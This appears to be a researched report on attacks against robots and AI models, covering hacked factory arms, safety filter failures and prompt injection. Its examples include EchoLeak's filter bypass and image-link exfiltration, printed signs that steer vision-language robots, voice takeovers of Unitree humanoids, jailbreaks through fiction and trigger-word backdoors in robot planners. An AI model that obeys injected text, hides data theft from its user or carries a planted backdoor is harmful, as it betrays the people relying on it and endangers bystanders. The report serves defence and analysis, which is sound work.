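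Middleware that checks who sent each message will reject commands from an unknown program. But an intruder with root access may be able to copy a trusted program's credentials or turn the check off. The intruder's commands then reach the control loops, which convert them into joint movements. If those loops run on the compromised computer, the intruder may also be able to change their limits. The most dependable place to stop the attack is therefore hardware that the intruder can't reprogram, such as a motor controller with its own fixed speed limit. But Surve and colleagues found that the physical layer was consistently weak in the three humanoids they assessed.

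A defence also has to act quickly, because a humanoid's control loops often run in less than 10 milliseconds. One intrusion-prevention system in the survey took 0.8 to 1.2 seconds to react to unauthorised commands on a service robot. That may be fast enough to stop a slow, wheeled machine, but a walking robot with a 10-millisecond loop would make about 100 adjustments to its balance in that time.

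Surve and colleagues used their layers to score robots' security. They estimated how much of each attack a robot's defences would stop, giving more weight to attacks that were more likely or more harmful. Digit, a warehouse humanoid, scored 79.5%, the G1 EDU 48.9%, and Pepper, an older social robot, 39.9%. The estimates came from datasheets and other public documents, not from attacking the robots.

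The calculation also assumes that defences fail independently. If two defences each stop half of the attempts at an attack, the formula gives them a combined effectiveness of 1 − (0.5 × 0.5), or 75%. That is reasonable if an attacker has to defeat them separately. If both run on one computer, an intruder with root access might disable them together, and the true figure would be close to zero. Surve and colleagues varied their estimates by up to 25% to see how stable the scores were, but this doesn't test whether the defences fail independently. The scores are more useful for finding a particular robot's weak layers than for predicting whether it would withstand a break-in.

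### Factory arms

Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (11 May 2026) describes a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software on the company's collaborative robot arms. The flaw let an attacker run commands on an arm's operating system without logging in, provided the owner had switched on a network service called the Dashboard Server and the attacker could reach it. Company firewalls usually block direct connections from the internet, so the most likely attacker is someone already inside the factory's network, perhaps through an infected office laptop. Version 5.25.1 fixes the flaw. Owners who can't update can turn the service off or restrict it to trusted computers.

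The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, which reflects how easily and completely an attacker can take over the computer. The score doesn't account for injuries, so it would be the same for an arm behind a fence and an arm next to a worker. Universal Robots doesn't say whether an attacker could also change the arm's speed and force limits, which would matter far more to the worker.

Neither the company nor the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, knew of any attacks using the flaw when they published their warnings. CISA's *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (2026) marked the flaw as automatable, meaning that an attacker could write a program to take over one vulnerable arm after another. An entry in a vulnerability database, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38911 · Universal Robots · Polyscope* (2026), has since listed the flaw as "confirmed to be exploited in the wild". But OffSeq, a service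 that tracks vulnerabilities, had recorded no evidence of exploitation as of 30 October 2026, so the claim needs confirmation.

#### The 2017 experiments

Experiments from 2017 give a better idea of what an intruder could do after taking over a factory arm. Quarta and colleagues, from Politecnico di Milano and the security firm Trend Micro, attacked an ABB IRB140, a six-jointed arm in a cage. They assumed the attacker could reach the arm over the network but had no password. They found several flaws that together gave them control of the arm's main computer and the handheld unit operators use to program it.

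The researchers first targeted the arm's accuracy. A controller compares each joint's position with where it should be, and pushes harder when the error is larger. They halved the setting for how strongly it corrects errors in the first joint, then had the arm move in a straight line. Its tip strayed less than 2 millimetres from the normal path, which they wrote could be enough to destroy the part, depending on the job.

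Next, they altered the handheld unit's software so that its display showed manual mode with the motors off while the arm was in automatic mode with the motors on. A worker who trusted the display might walk up to an arm that an attacker could start at any moment. The emergency stop would presumably still have worked, because it had its own electrical connection to the safety controller, but the worker would have had to realise something was wrong before pressing it.

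The researchers also prepared settings intended to force the joints past their physical limits. They didn't start the robot with these settings because it might have wrecked itself. Instead, they showed them to a technician who normally operated the arm and who confirmed that the effect would be destructive. This informed prediction is weaker evidence than the measured change in the arm's path.

The experiments showed that an attacker who controlled the main computer could make an arm less accurate and deceive its operator without defeating the hardwired safety controller. ABB fixed most of the flaws, and the experiments don't show that its current arms are vulnerable.

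#### Half a degree

An attacker could also shift an arm's position without making its movement look strange. Each joint has a sensor that measures its angle, and the controller corrects the measurement using stored calibration data. If an attacker added an error of 0.5 degrees to the base joint's calibration data, the controller's reading would match the intended angle, but the arm would be pointing half a degree to one side.

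The distance that the tip moves is the arm's reach multiplied by the angle in radians. For an arm reaching 0.8 metres, this is:

0.8 m × (0.5 × π ÷ 180) ≈ 0.007 m, or about 7 millimetres.

A hacked robot arm could put a weld next to a seam instead of on it. The arm would still move smoothly, at normal speed and force, so nothing would trigger the safety controller. Someone watching probably wouldn't notice either. Measuring the finished parts would reveal the error, but a smaller error of 0.05 degrees would shift the tip by only 0.7 millimetres, which is harder to catch and still too much for some precision work. If the parts were for cars, the people in danger might be passengers rather than factory workers.

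#### What a working safety system prevents

Trend Micro and Politecnico di Milano later studied the programming systems of eight robot makers. Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Hidden Risks of Industrial Automation Programming* describes a flaw in ROS-Industrial, a free toolkit for factory robots, through which forged network messages could move a robot's arm. In the demonstration, the safety system was not correctly configured, and the tool at the end of the arm fell off. Trend Micro expected that a correctly configured safety system would make it hard for attackers to cause damaging movements, though they could still cause small ones and interrupt production. This judgement is more convincing because Trend Micro sells security products and has little reason to play down the danger.

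An attacker may only want to interrupt production. A safety system that stops the robot whenever something looks wrong also gives an attacker a way to keep stopping it. Quarta and colleagues quote a vice president at the robot maker FANUC who said unplanned downtime could cost up to $20,000 a minute in lost profit. A criminal could demand a ransom by threatening to stop production, without hurting anybody.

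### Humanoids

Stopping is usually the safest response to a problem for a robot arm bolted to the floor. But a standing humanoid has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so if an emergency stop cuts power to its motors, it may fall on the person who pressed the button. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not an Accident* that even an automatic move to a fixed recovery pose can make a humanoid fall or hit something.

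A safer emergency stop would let the robot keep its balance while it slowed down, sat or knelt. This works only if its balance software keeps running, and an intruder may control the computer that runs it. Designers could run basic balance control on separate, protected hardware, but that hardware would be much more complicated than the relays in a factory arm.

Bao and colleagues tested a different protection, a safety filter, which is software that checks each movement command before it reaches the motors. If a command would bring the robot too close to an obstacle, the filter replaces it with the most similar command that meets its safety rule. Some filters have mathematical guarantees against collisions, which is why they interest companies that want humanoids to work around people.

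The October 2026 paper reports failures in all seven filters the researchers tested. They assumed an attacker who could only ask the robot to do an extra task, as any user might, without breaking into it. The original task and the extra one were each safe alone, but when the robot did the extra task and then returned to the original, it hit an obstacle or got stuck.

The researchers found these failures in simulation, then reproduced one randomly chosen failure per filter on a real Unitree G1. For safety and cost reasons, they used only the robot's upper body and a stationary obstacle. The tests didn't show how badly such a collision would hurt someone.

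The failures came from a setting that determines how quickly the robot must move back to safety. A fast-moving arm can't turn away in time if the setting is too low, but if it is too high, the motors can't do what the filter requires, so the filter has no valid command to send. In one case, raising the setting prevented the collision, but raising it further brought the failure back. The right value depends on the robot's task and surroundings, and the researchers know of no general method for finding it.

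Bao and colleagues' search program caused a failure in 65.5% of its attempts, compared with 35.2% for random guessing. The first rate is 1.86 times the second, although the paper's abstract gives the difference as threefold. The body of the paper also gives the number of scenarios as both 35 and 40. These percentages don't measure how often a humanoid would fail in use, because the researchers chose scenarios where they already knew an attack was possible, and they acknowledge that they don't know how common such scenarios are. Their attacker also knew the filter's settings, the positions of the obstacles and the robot's next task, which would be realistic in some public places but not in most homes.

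The results still weaken the case for using a safety filter as a humanoid's main protection. An attacker with root access might not need this knowledge, because they may be able to turn the filter off if it runs on the computer they have taken over.

### Injuries and damage on record

In laboratory experiments, researchers have made robots fall as well as collide. Surve and colleagues describe an experiment in which small disturbances to motion-sensor readings made a four-legged robot, the ANYmal C, fall in 87% of trials. In another, programs competing for processor time made a small humanoid, the ROBOTIS OP3, fall over by disrupting its balance loop. Interference with a robot's sensors or software can therefore make it fall, but in both cases the researchers chose the conditions and had access that an attacker might struggle to get.

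Hackers have also carried out real attacks on moving robots, such as the hijacking of Ecovacs vacuums in 2024. Those attacks were frightening, but a robot vacuum is small and low to the ground, so they are weak evidence of what a hijacked humanoid or factory arm would do.

Attackers have reached more dangerous machines that weren't robots. Quarta and colleagues mention a 2014 attack that left a German steel mill unable to shut down a blast furnace. They also cite 295 security incidents reported to the US response team for industrial control systems in 2015, 22 of which reached the core of critical control systems. These cases make a damaging attack on factory robots more believable, though none of them is an example of one.

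Surve and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that there had been no major, publicly documented cyberattacks on humanoid robots. They had searched four databases of academic papers, found 530 papers and selected 89. This was a good way to find laboratory attacks, but it could have missed an injury that appeared only in a workplace accident report, a court file or a local newspaper. It also excluded research on industrial machines without humanoid features. Their statement is evidence that no attack on a humanoid had become widely known by then, but it doesn't show that a hacked robot has never injured anyone.

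Some attacks could also look like ordinary accidents. If somebody had used the false ABB display to hurt a worker, investigators would have found an arm in automatic mode and a person too close. Unless they examined the handheld unit's software, they might have blamed the worker.

### The EU's Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) should make this kind of tampering harder to carry out and easier to discover. It requires makers to design control systems that withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, as far as the circumstances and risks require. Connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. Makers must also protect safety-critical software and data from accidental or deliberate corruption.

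The machine itself must collect evidence of any changes to this software, authorized or not. It must also log each version of the safety software installed after its sale and keep that record for five years after the installation. With records like these, an investigator would have a better chance of telling a hacked robot from a faulty one, provided the intruder couldn't erase them.

The Machinery Regulation covers physical hazards, while the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of connected products more broadly, including flaws that only expose data. A robot that leaked its owner's video would mainly be a problem under the Cyber Resilience Act, but one that let a stranger raise its speed limit could break both laws. The Machinery Regulation lets makers run safety functions in software, without separate hardware, if they can show that the software is safe enough. Factory arms already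 in use don't have to meet the new requirements unless someone substantially modifies them.

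## Hidden instructions in what AI models read, see and hear

An attacker can also take control of an AI system without breaking into its computer. If an AI model decides what the system does next, the attacker may only need to get the right words to the model, in an email, on a web page, on a printed sign or out loud. This is called prompt injection, and it works on office assistants and some robots for the same reason.

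### Why models confuse documents with orders

A language model breaks its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly calculates a likely next token. The input combines the company's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents the assistant has opened. Training makes the model likely to obey the company and the user, and to treat documents as information. But nothing in the calculation reliably distinguishes a user's order from one in an email.

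David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 because he thought many security professionals misunderstood prompt injection. He gives the example of a recruiter whose AI system scores job applications. An applicant gets approved by hiding a sentence in their CV that tells the system to approve them.

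They tend to compare it with SQL injection, an attack on websites that is nearly 30 years old. A badly written website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, so the visitor can type something that the database will run. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never runs the text. David C argues that language models have no equivalent. Developers can put labels around an email and train the model to ignore instructions inside them, and he cites Microsoft research in which labels made attacks harder. But the labels only make the model less likely to follow the email's instructions and can't guarantee that it won't.

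The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the attacker was usually the person typing into the chatbot. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker plants instructions where the victim's assistant is likely to read them, without interacting with it directly. The researchers showed that text on a web page, invisible to the person viewing it, could change the behaviour of Microsoft's Bing Chat when the chatbot read the page. They also attacked code-completion tools and test applications they had built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

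Greshake and colleagues anticipated many later attacks, including data theft through assistants that can read and send email. They also described a worm that spreads as text. An email assistant reads a malicious message and sends copies to the user's contacts, whose assistants do the same. Their worked examples showed that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would succeed.

### EchoLeak

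Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can search an employee's emails and files to answer questions. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email from a stranger could make it leak what it retrieved. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, is known as EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak* (2025).

The attacker's email contained only text, so there was no malware for a scanner to detect. Microsoft had a filter for prompt injection, but the researchers got past it by phrasing the instructions as if they were meant for the employee. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a work question. Copilot then searched for relevant material and added the attacker's email and internal documents to the model's input. The model followed the email's instructions and selected sensitive information from the rest of the input.

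Copilot couldn't send emails by itself, so the researchers used an image to get the information out. When an app displays an image from the internet, it requests it from a web address, and that address can contain stolen text. Microsoft had tried to prevent this by having Copilot remove outside links from its answers and having the app load images only from approved domains. But the link filter missed one way of writing a link, and one of the approved domains belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request, so that service could pass the data to the attacker.

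Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee only had to use Copilot normally, without opening an attachment or following a link. An attacker could have obtained information from any email or file that Copilot could open for that employee. The attacker could also include an instruction in the malicious email for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee might have noticed at most a broken image.

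Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to install anything. Aim Security published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Under both ratings, an outsider could exploit the flaw over the internet without an account.

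EchoLeak's novelty was that it could extract data from Copilot without the user clicking a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. A malicious email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, but the data left only if the user clicked that link. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to extract data from an AI product in real use, a claim that needs some qualification given the earlier flaw.

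A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with visually hidden instructions could make the tool search the inbox and send the results to the attacker by visiting a web address that contained them. The request came from the AI service's servers, not the user's computer, so an employer monitoring its own machines might have seen nothing unusual. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August.

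### When an injection becomes serious

EchoLeak worked because Copilot read email from strangers, could reach internal files, and ran in an app that loaded outside images. The email carried the attacker's instructions, the files held private data, and loading an image sent that data out. If any one of these had been missing, the attack would have failed or exposed little worth stealing.

A tool that only summarises public web pages meets just one of these conditions. An injection can still make it give a false summary, which matters if the reader relies on it, but the tool can't reveal the reader's emails. The risk rises sharply when somebody connects the same tool to a mailbox and lets it send messages. Each connection may seem reasonable on its own, and the person adding the last one may not realise that the tool now meets all the conditions.

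An agent that can delete files, make payments or move a robot's arms and legs is dangerous as soon as it reads a stranger's text, even if it has no access to private data. David C advises developers to assume that a successful attacker can do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow.

### Why a 1% success rate isn't reassuring

Suppose a model resists 99% of injection attempts. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the probability that all of them fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, so the probability of at least one success is:

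1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. To keep that chance below 1% over 100 attempts, the model would have to resist about 9,999 in every 10,000. A criminal could easily make 100 attempts, because emails cost almost nothing to send. An attacker who doesn't care which company they rob could also email 10,000 people once each and expect about 100 successes.

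Real attempts aren't fully independent. If a model ignores an email once, it will probably ignore the same email again, so sending it 100 times may achieve little. But a sensible attacker changes the email after each failure, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. Repeated attempts also give the defender a chance to notice. David C recommends logging what the model reads and does, because an attacker will probably need practice and the failed attempts may show up in the logs.

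AI developers report tests of prompt injection in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. A 1% chance that each attempt succeeds is much worse than a 1% chance that any of 100 attempts succeeds, so a reported success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one it measures. It also matters whether the testers could adapt their attacks to the model or had to use a fixed list, which the developer may have used in training. A low success rate against a fixed list shows that the model resists known attacks, but it is weak evidence that the model would resist a determined attacker who also knows those attacks and can try others.

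Filters that look for suspicious text have a similar weakness, because there are endless ways to rephrase an instruction. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's filter with ordinary business language. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) catalogues 19 disguised payloads, in five categories, for getting past a firewall meant to block injected instructions in robots that use the ROS 2 toolkit. David C warns buyers about any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

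### Limiting what the agent can do

David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way that SQL injection was. His reasoning is based on how today's language models work, so it wouldn't apply to a future model that truly separated instructions from documents. He suggests treating today's models as an "inherently confusable deputy" until someone builds one. A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special permissions on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can normally fix such a program, but he thinks they can't fully fix a language model, so they should limit what it can do.

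When a model processes information from someone, its permissions should drop to what that person would have, according to a rule that came out of a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger can't search an employee's files, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to search them either. Ordinary software has to enforce the rule, because a model that an attacker has fooled can't be trusted to follow it.

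One defense against hidden instructions is to split the work between two models. Suppose a user asks an assistant to add the meetings from this morning's emails to a calendar. A planning model receives only that request and writes out the steps: open this morning's emails, find dates and times, create calendar entries. A second model reads the emails but has no tools, and can only fill in the dates and times. A malicious email might still put a fake meeting in the calendar, but it can't make the assistant search for passwords, because that step isn't in the plan and the model that reads the email can't add it.

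Unlike any filter, this protection works no matter how cleverly the attacker writes. It also makes the assistant less useful. A user who says "do whatever my manager asks in her latest email" wants the email to change the plan, but a strict version of this design would have to refuse or ask for approval. Reddy and Gujral accept a similar drawback when they recommend keeping outside emails apart from internal documents, because Copilot would then miss some relevant information.

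David C's view that the model will remain possible to fool is compatible with the work of the designers of such systems, who try to limit what an attacker gains by fooling it. The NCSC article recommends two design papers from 2025 for this reason, one by researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH. If a job can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that it may not be a good use for a language model.

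### Have real attackers used it?

Neither EchoLeak nor ShadowLeak has any known victims. Researchers found both flaws and reported them privately, as they did with the Copilot flaw of 2024. David C writes that prompt injection attacks are regularly reported, but he gives no count and doesn't separate crimes from researchers' demonstrations. These reports are strong evidence that widely used assistants have been vulnerable, but much weaker evidence that people have been harmed as a result.

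The lack of known victims is only partly reassuring, because these attacks are hard to notice. A company whose employee saw a broken image would have had little reason to investigate. Criminals may also have easier methods for now, such as stealing passwords, and could turn to prompt injection as companies give their assistants more access. David C fears a repeat of SQL injection, which researchers described in the 1990s but peaked only around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites.

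### Robots that obey signs

An attacker can inject instructions through a robot's camera, just as they can through an email. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University tested this with printed signs in *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025). They studied vehicles and drones controlled by a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text. The robot's other software turns an output such as "stop" into movement. UC Santa Cruz (2026) describes the study as the first academic exploration of this kind of attack on robots.

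For the physical test, the researchers parked one small robotic vehicle in front of another, so the second should have stopped. They put a printed sign on or near the parked vehicle, photographed the scene from the second vehicle's viewpoint in different positions and lighting, and recorded how often the model output a command to drive on.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside it |
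|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

The "no sign" column matters because a model can make dangerous mistakes without an attacker. Without the sign, InternVL would still have driven into the obstacle about one time in six. The sign caused nearly all of GPT-4o's failures. In one case, the model's written reasoning mentioned that the vehicle could collide with something if it moved forward, but then gave the sign as a reason to think it was safe.

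To make the signs more effective, the researchers used a computer search to choose their wording and appearance. Wording mattered more. In a simulated drone landing with GPT-4o, a poorly worded sign with an improved appearance succeeded 6.3% of the time, compared with 25.5% for a well-worded sign with a plain appearance and 72.8% for a well-worded sign with an improved appearance. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also fooled a driving system, so bystanders might not understand a sign that a robot follows.

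The attacker in these tests knew the robot's task and its standing instructions, and could practise on the same model beforehand. An attacker could plausibly do the same with a popular commercial robot, but would find it harder with a custom one. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and success rates may differ for newer models.

The obvious defences would make such robots less useful. A household robot could take orders only from people it recognises, but a car on a public road has to respond to strangers, such as a road worker holding a sign. Making the model ignore all written text would create the same problem. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate for its situation and its mission, which is much harder than checking who gave it.

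#### The flyer and the robot dog

The robot security firm VicOne demonstrated an attack on a robot dog at the CYBERSEC 2026 conference in Taiwan. It had trained the dog's vision-language-action model to respond to pictures. The dog took up a fighting pose when shown a boxer and made a heart shape with its front legs when shown a smiling woman. A researcher then held a conference flyer in front of the woman's picture. The flyer had some enlarged, bold text about fighting, and the dog switched from making a heart to throwing punches, according to *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, an article in the Taiwanese technology publication iThome.

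VicOne trained the model itself, and iThome doesn't give the make of the robot, the number of trials or a success rate. The flyer also covered the picture that normally produced the heart, so without a test using a blank flyer, it isn't clear how much of the change came from the text. The demonstration illustrates the danger well, but the CHAI experiments are much better evidence for it.

VicOne's chief executive also pointed out that flaws in robots' AI models lack a tracking system like the CVE catalogue. EchoLeak got a CVE number because it was a flaw in one company's product that the company could fix. A sign that fools many robots using the same model is harder to record this way, so the CVE catalogue will probably undercount these attacks.

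#### Black Hat 2026

In August 2026, a team called BT6 showed at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas that it could make a Unitree Go2 robot dog behave aggressively through its camera and microphone. BT6 didn't need to break into the controller, steal a password or change the firmware. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that the demonstration used Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0, which are much newer than the models in the CHAI tests.

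In one experiment, people spoke near the robot, and the model treated their words as part of its situation and could choose more aggressive behaviour. BT6 compared the robot's behaviour before, during and after the speech. In another experiment, the robot read a QR code that contained an instruction to run up to a person and jump. The team described three ways this can go wrong: the robot may move against its original task or safety rules, start treating the attacker as its operator, or ignore or delay the real operator's later commands. The last would be especially dangerous if somebody were trying to stop the robot.

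BT6 also examined the Go2's firmware and reported a built-in skill whose name refers to attacking people, as well as a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. The name doesn't show what the skill does, but the command could remove a protection that bystanders depend on. Antipov gives no success rates. The results are for a Go2 running these particular models, and a robot with different AI software might respond differently.

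### A spoken takeover in Shanghai

The attacks at Black Hat changed the robot's decisions. Participants at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai, went further and took over a robot's computer by speaking to the robot. The most detailed account is from Fanatical Futurist (2025), a technology blog. The robot was an internet-connected Unitree humanoid that cost about 100,000 yuan ($14,200) and had a built-in AI agent for talking to people. The participants exploited a flaw in the agent to gain full control of the robot.

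They then used the hijacked humanoid to infect a second, offline robot in less than three minutes. On command, a hacked robot walked up to a mannequin and struck it. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* also reports that the compromised robots spread the attack to others. Neither account gives the number of trials.

A technical talk, *Skynet Starter Kit* by Qu, Xu and Xiao, appears to describe the same work. They report using prompt injection on the AI agent in Unitree's robots to run their own code with root access. Fooling the model shouldn't be enough to do this. The agent must also have had some route to the robot's operating system, and whoever built it gave that route far more power than a conversation requires. If the robot could only answer questions and choose from a short list of gestures, an attacker might still have made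 it say something foolish, but couldn't have taken control of its computer this way.

The blog's account of how the second robot was infected is less certain. It says the infection spread over NFC, the technology in contactless bank cards, which normally works over a few centimetres. Qu and colleagues list Bluetooth, long-range radio, internet video connections and cloud services among the routes they attacked, but not NFC. Bluetooth seems more likely, given the other attacks on Unitree robots, and the mention of NFC may come from a misreading of a phrase about short-range wireless.

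A voice attack requires a person or loudspeaker close enough for the robot to hear. Qu and two colleagues at the security firm Darknavy also report a flaw in Unitree's cloud services that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet, which would be a much greater danger to owners as a group. In *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, Qiao (2025) describes Qu taking over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at a reporter from the news outlet Yicai, swinging its fist. Qiao doesn't say whether Qu used speech, so this is evidence of how quickly an expert can take over the robot, but not of how reliable the voice attack is.

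Some attacks on AI robots use spoken or written instructions from the user rather than indirect injections. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes tests in which Barez and his colleagues gave the robots instructions directly. The robots refused openly malicious orders but complied when the researchers presented the same kind of request as fiction. One commercial robot dog went looking for crowds as places to put an explosive device. Getting around a refusal this way is usually called a jailbreak. A robot that ignores instructions on strangers' signs could still help an owner who wants to hurt somebody. Barez uses the phrase "going rogue", but in his tests people led the robots to do harm.

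### Backdoors in robot planners

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the model in advance. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off, and in a language model the trigger can be a single unusual word. In *MuTRAP*, a paper accepted for the 2026 robotics conference IROS, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) put backdoors in the software that plans a robot's tasks.

In the systems MuTRAP targets, the robot sends a request such as "make coffee" to a large language model on a central server and gets back a list of actions. The robot's developer adapts the model to a particular job by training a soft prompt, a small set of learned numbers that goes in front of every request. The attacker needs either access to the soft prompt's training or a way to supply its training data, and later needs a way to get the trigger word into a request. The attacker can't change the central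 model or the robot.

The researchers trained soft prompts for seven language models using 5,000 examples of household tasks, mostly with 10% of the training data poisoned. Each backdoor had two trigger words. The models produced every step of the harmful plan in 97.3% to 100% of cases when a request contained a trigger, and behaved harmlessly at least 99.4% of the time when it didn't. These figures measure the written plans, not what a robot did with them. The models were also fairly small, and the oldest, GPT-2 Large, dates from 2019.

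A backdoor is only useful to an attacker if nobody notices it. When the researchers used older methods to choose ten triggers, random words also set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time, so an owner would soon have discovered the problem. With their own method, that rate fell to 2.5%. They also used five of the models to plan six ordinary household tasks and ran the plans in a simulator. The average success rate ranged from 37% to 69% without the backdoor and from 45% to 71% with it. The owner of a compromised robot would therefore have seen no drop in performance, although a planner that fails this often at simple chores isn't ready for most homes.

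The researchers also tried the attack on a real robot, a UR5e arm from Universal Robots on a wheeled base with a camera overhead. The table held toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand. When a request to serve an apple included the trigger word, the planner added a step to cut the toy hand, and the robot carried out the plan. The paper doesn't give the number of physical trials, so there is no success rate to compare with the 97.3% to 100% for written plans.

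Backdoors also work on vision-language-action models. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) tested a backdoor on a real pick-and-place robot and found that a few poisoned training examples were enough to plant a trigger word that disabled the robot. They were particularly concerned about open-source robotics, where developers often trust training data from strangers.

#### PROTEA, a second model that checks the plan

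Several of the MuTRAP researchers also worked on a defence, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026). It uses another language model as a judge, which examines the robot's plan and stops it if something looks harmful. Harm can be difficult to spot when the steps that cause it are far apart. Pouring detergent into a glass may be part of cleaning, and pouring a glass into a coffee maker is normal, but together they could poison somebody.

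PROTEA first strips the room's description of objects irrelevant to the plan. It then checks the plan one action at a time. After each safe action, a model updates a record of where each object is and what has happened to it. By the time the robot picks up the glass again, the record should show that it contains detergent. This takes up to two model calls per action, so a 20-step plan could need 40 calls.

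To test it, the researchers took 750 harmless household plans and created malicious versions by adding harmful behaviour, such as starting a fire or throwing away a phone. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method in which the judge reads the whole plan at once. For the three models that did best with the simpler method, the results were:

| Judge | Whole plan: harmful plans caught | Whole plan: alarms that were correct | PROTEA: harmful plans caught | PROTEA: alarms that were correct |
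|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

PROTEA made these judges worse. They caught about as many harmful plans as before but raised many more false alarms, because an innocent action, such as walking towards a bin, can look suspicious on its own. PROTEA helped three other models that had missed more harmful plans when they read the whole plan at once. Phi-4, for instance, had caught only 50.7% of them. Removing irrelevant objects alone raised the weaker models' detection rates by up to about 30% on the harder plans.

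False alarms would be a bigger problem in a home than in this test. Assuming half of the test plans were harmful, Grok-3-mini's figures imply that it stopped about 7% of harmless plans when reading the whole plan and 43% with PROTEA. If one plan in 1,000 at home were malicious, even the whole-plan check would raise about 76 false alarms for each real one, and most owners would probably turn the check off.

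Altaweel and colleagues didn't test PROTEA on plans from MuTRAP's compromised planners. A judge would probably catch a plan as blatant as cutting a hand, unless someone had put a backdoor in the judge too. The method also needs a written plan to check, and vision-language-action models can turn images and orders straight into movements without listing their steps first. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* describes attacks designed to destabilise a robot's actions and one that steers them towards a chosen target. For robots like these, the check is better placed between the model and the motors. Barez recommends protections there that don't depend on the AI being right, such as zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter.

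## Theft, poisoning and hijacking of AI models

Criminals who attack an AI assistant often want the emails and files it can open, but the AI system itself is also worth attacking. The model's weights cost a great deal to develop, and a thief with a customer's password can run the model on expensive computers for free. People also trust the assistant, and a programmer may run its code after only a glance. An attacker who can change the model, or the software around it, may therefore be able to reach everyone who relies on it.

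### Stealing the weights

Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model on their own computers. The developer can't see what they use it for, ban them or turn it off. They can also train the model further, for example to stop it refusing dangerous requests.

In a 2024 study of how to protect model weights, the American research institute RAND calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work. The study identifies 38 ways to attack the weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each one, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on which attackers a developer could withstand. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive helped write the study, describes its method in *Securing AI Model Weights*.

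A developer at SL1 can keep out amateurs. SL3 is meant to withstand cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as an employee who takes a bribe. At SL5, a developer could withstand a state that had made stealing the weights a priority. SL2 and SL4 are intermediate steps. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimates that most leading developers are finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This is one person's guess, since companies don't publish their levels. If it is right, most leading developers couldn't stop a determined intelligence agency.

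The size of the weights gives the defender some help. A model with a trillion weights, each taking up two bytes, fills 2 terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, but sending it over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second takes:

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes about 18.5 days, so security staff have much longer to notice it.

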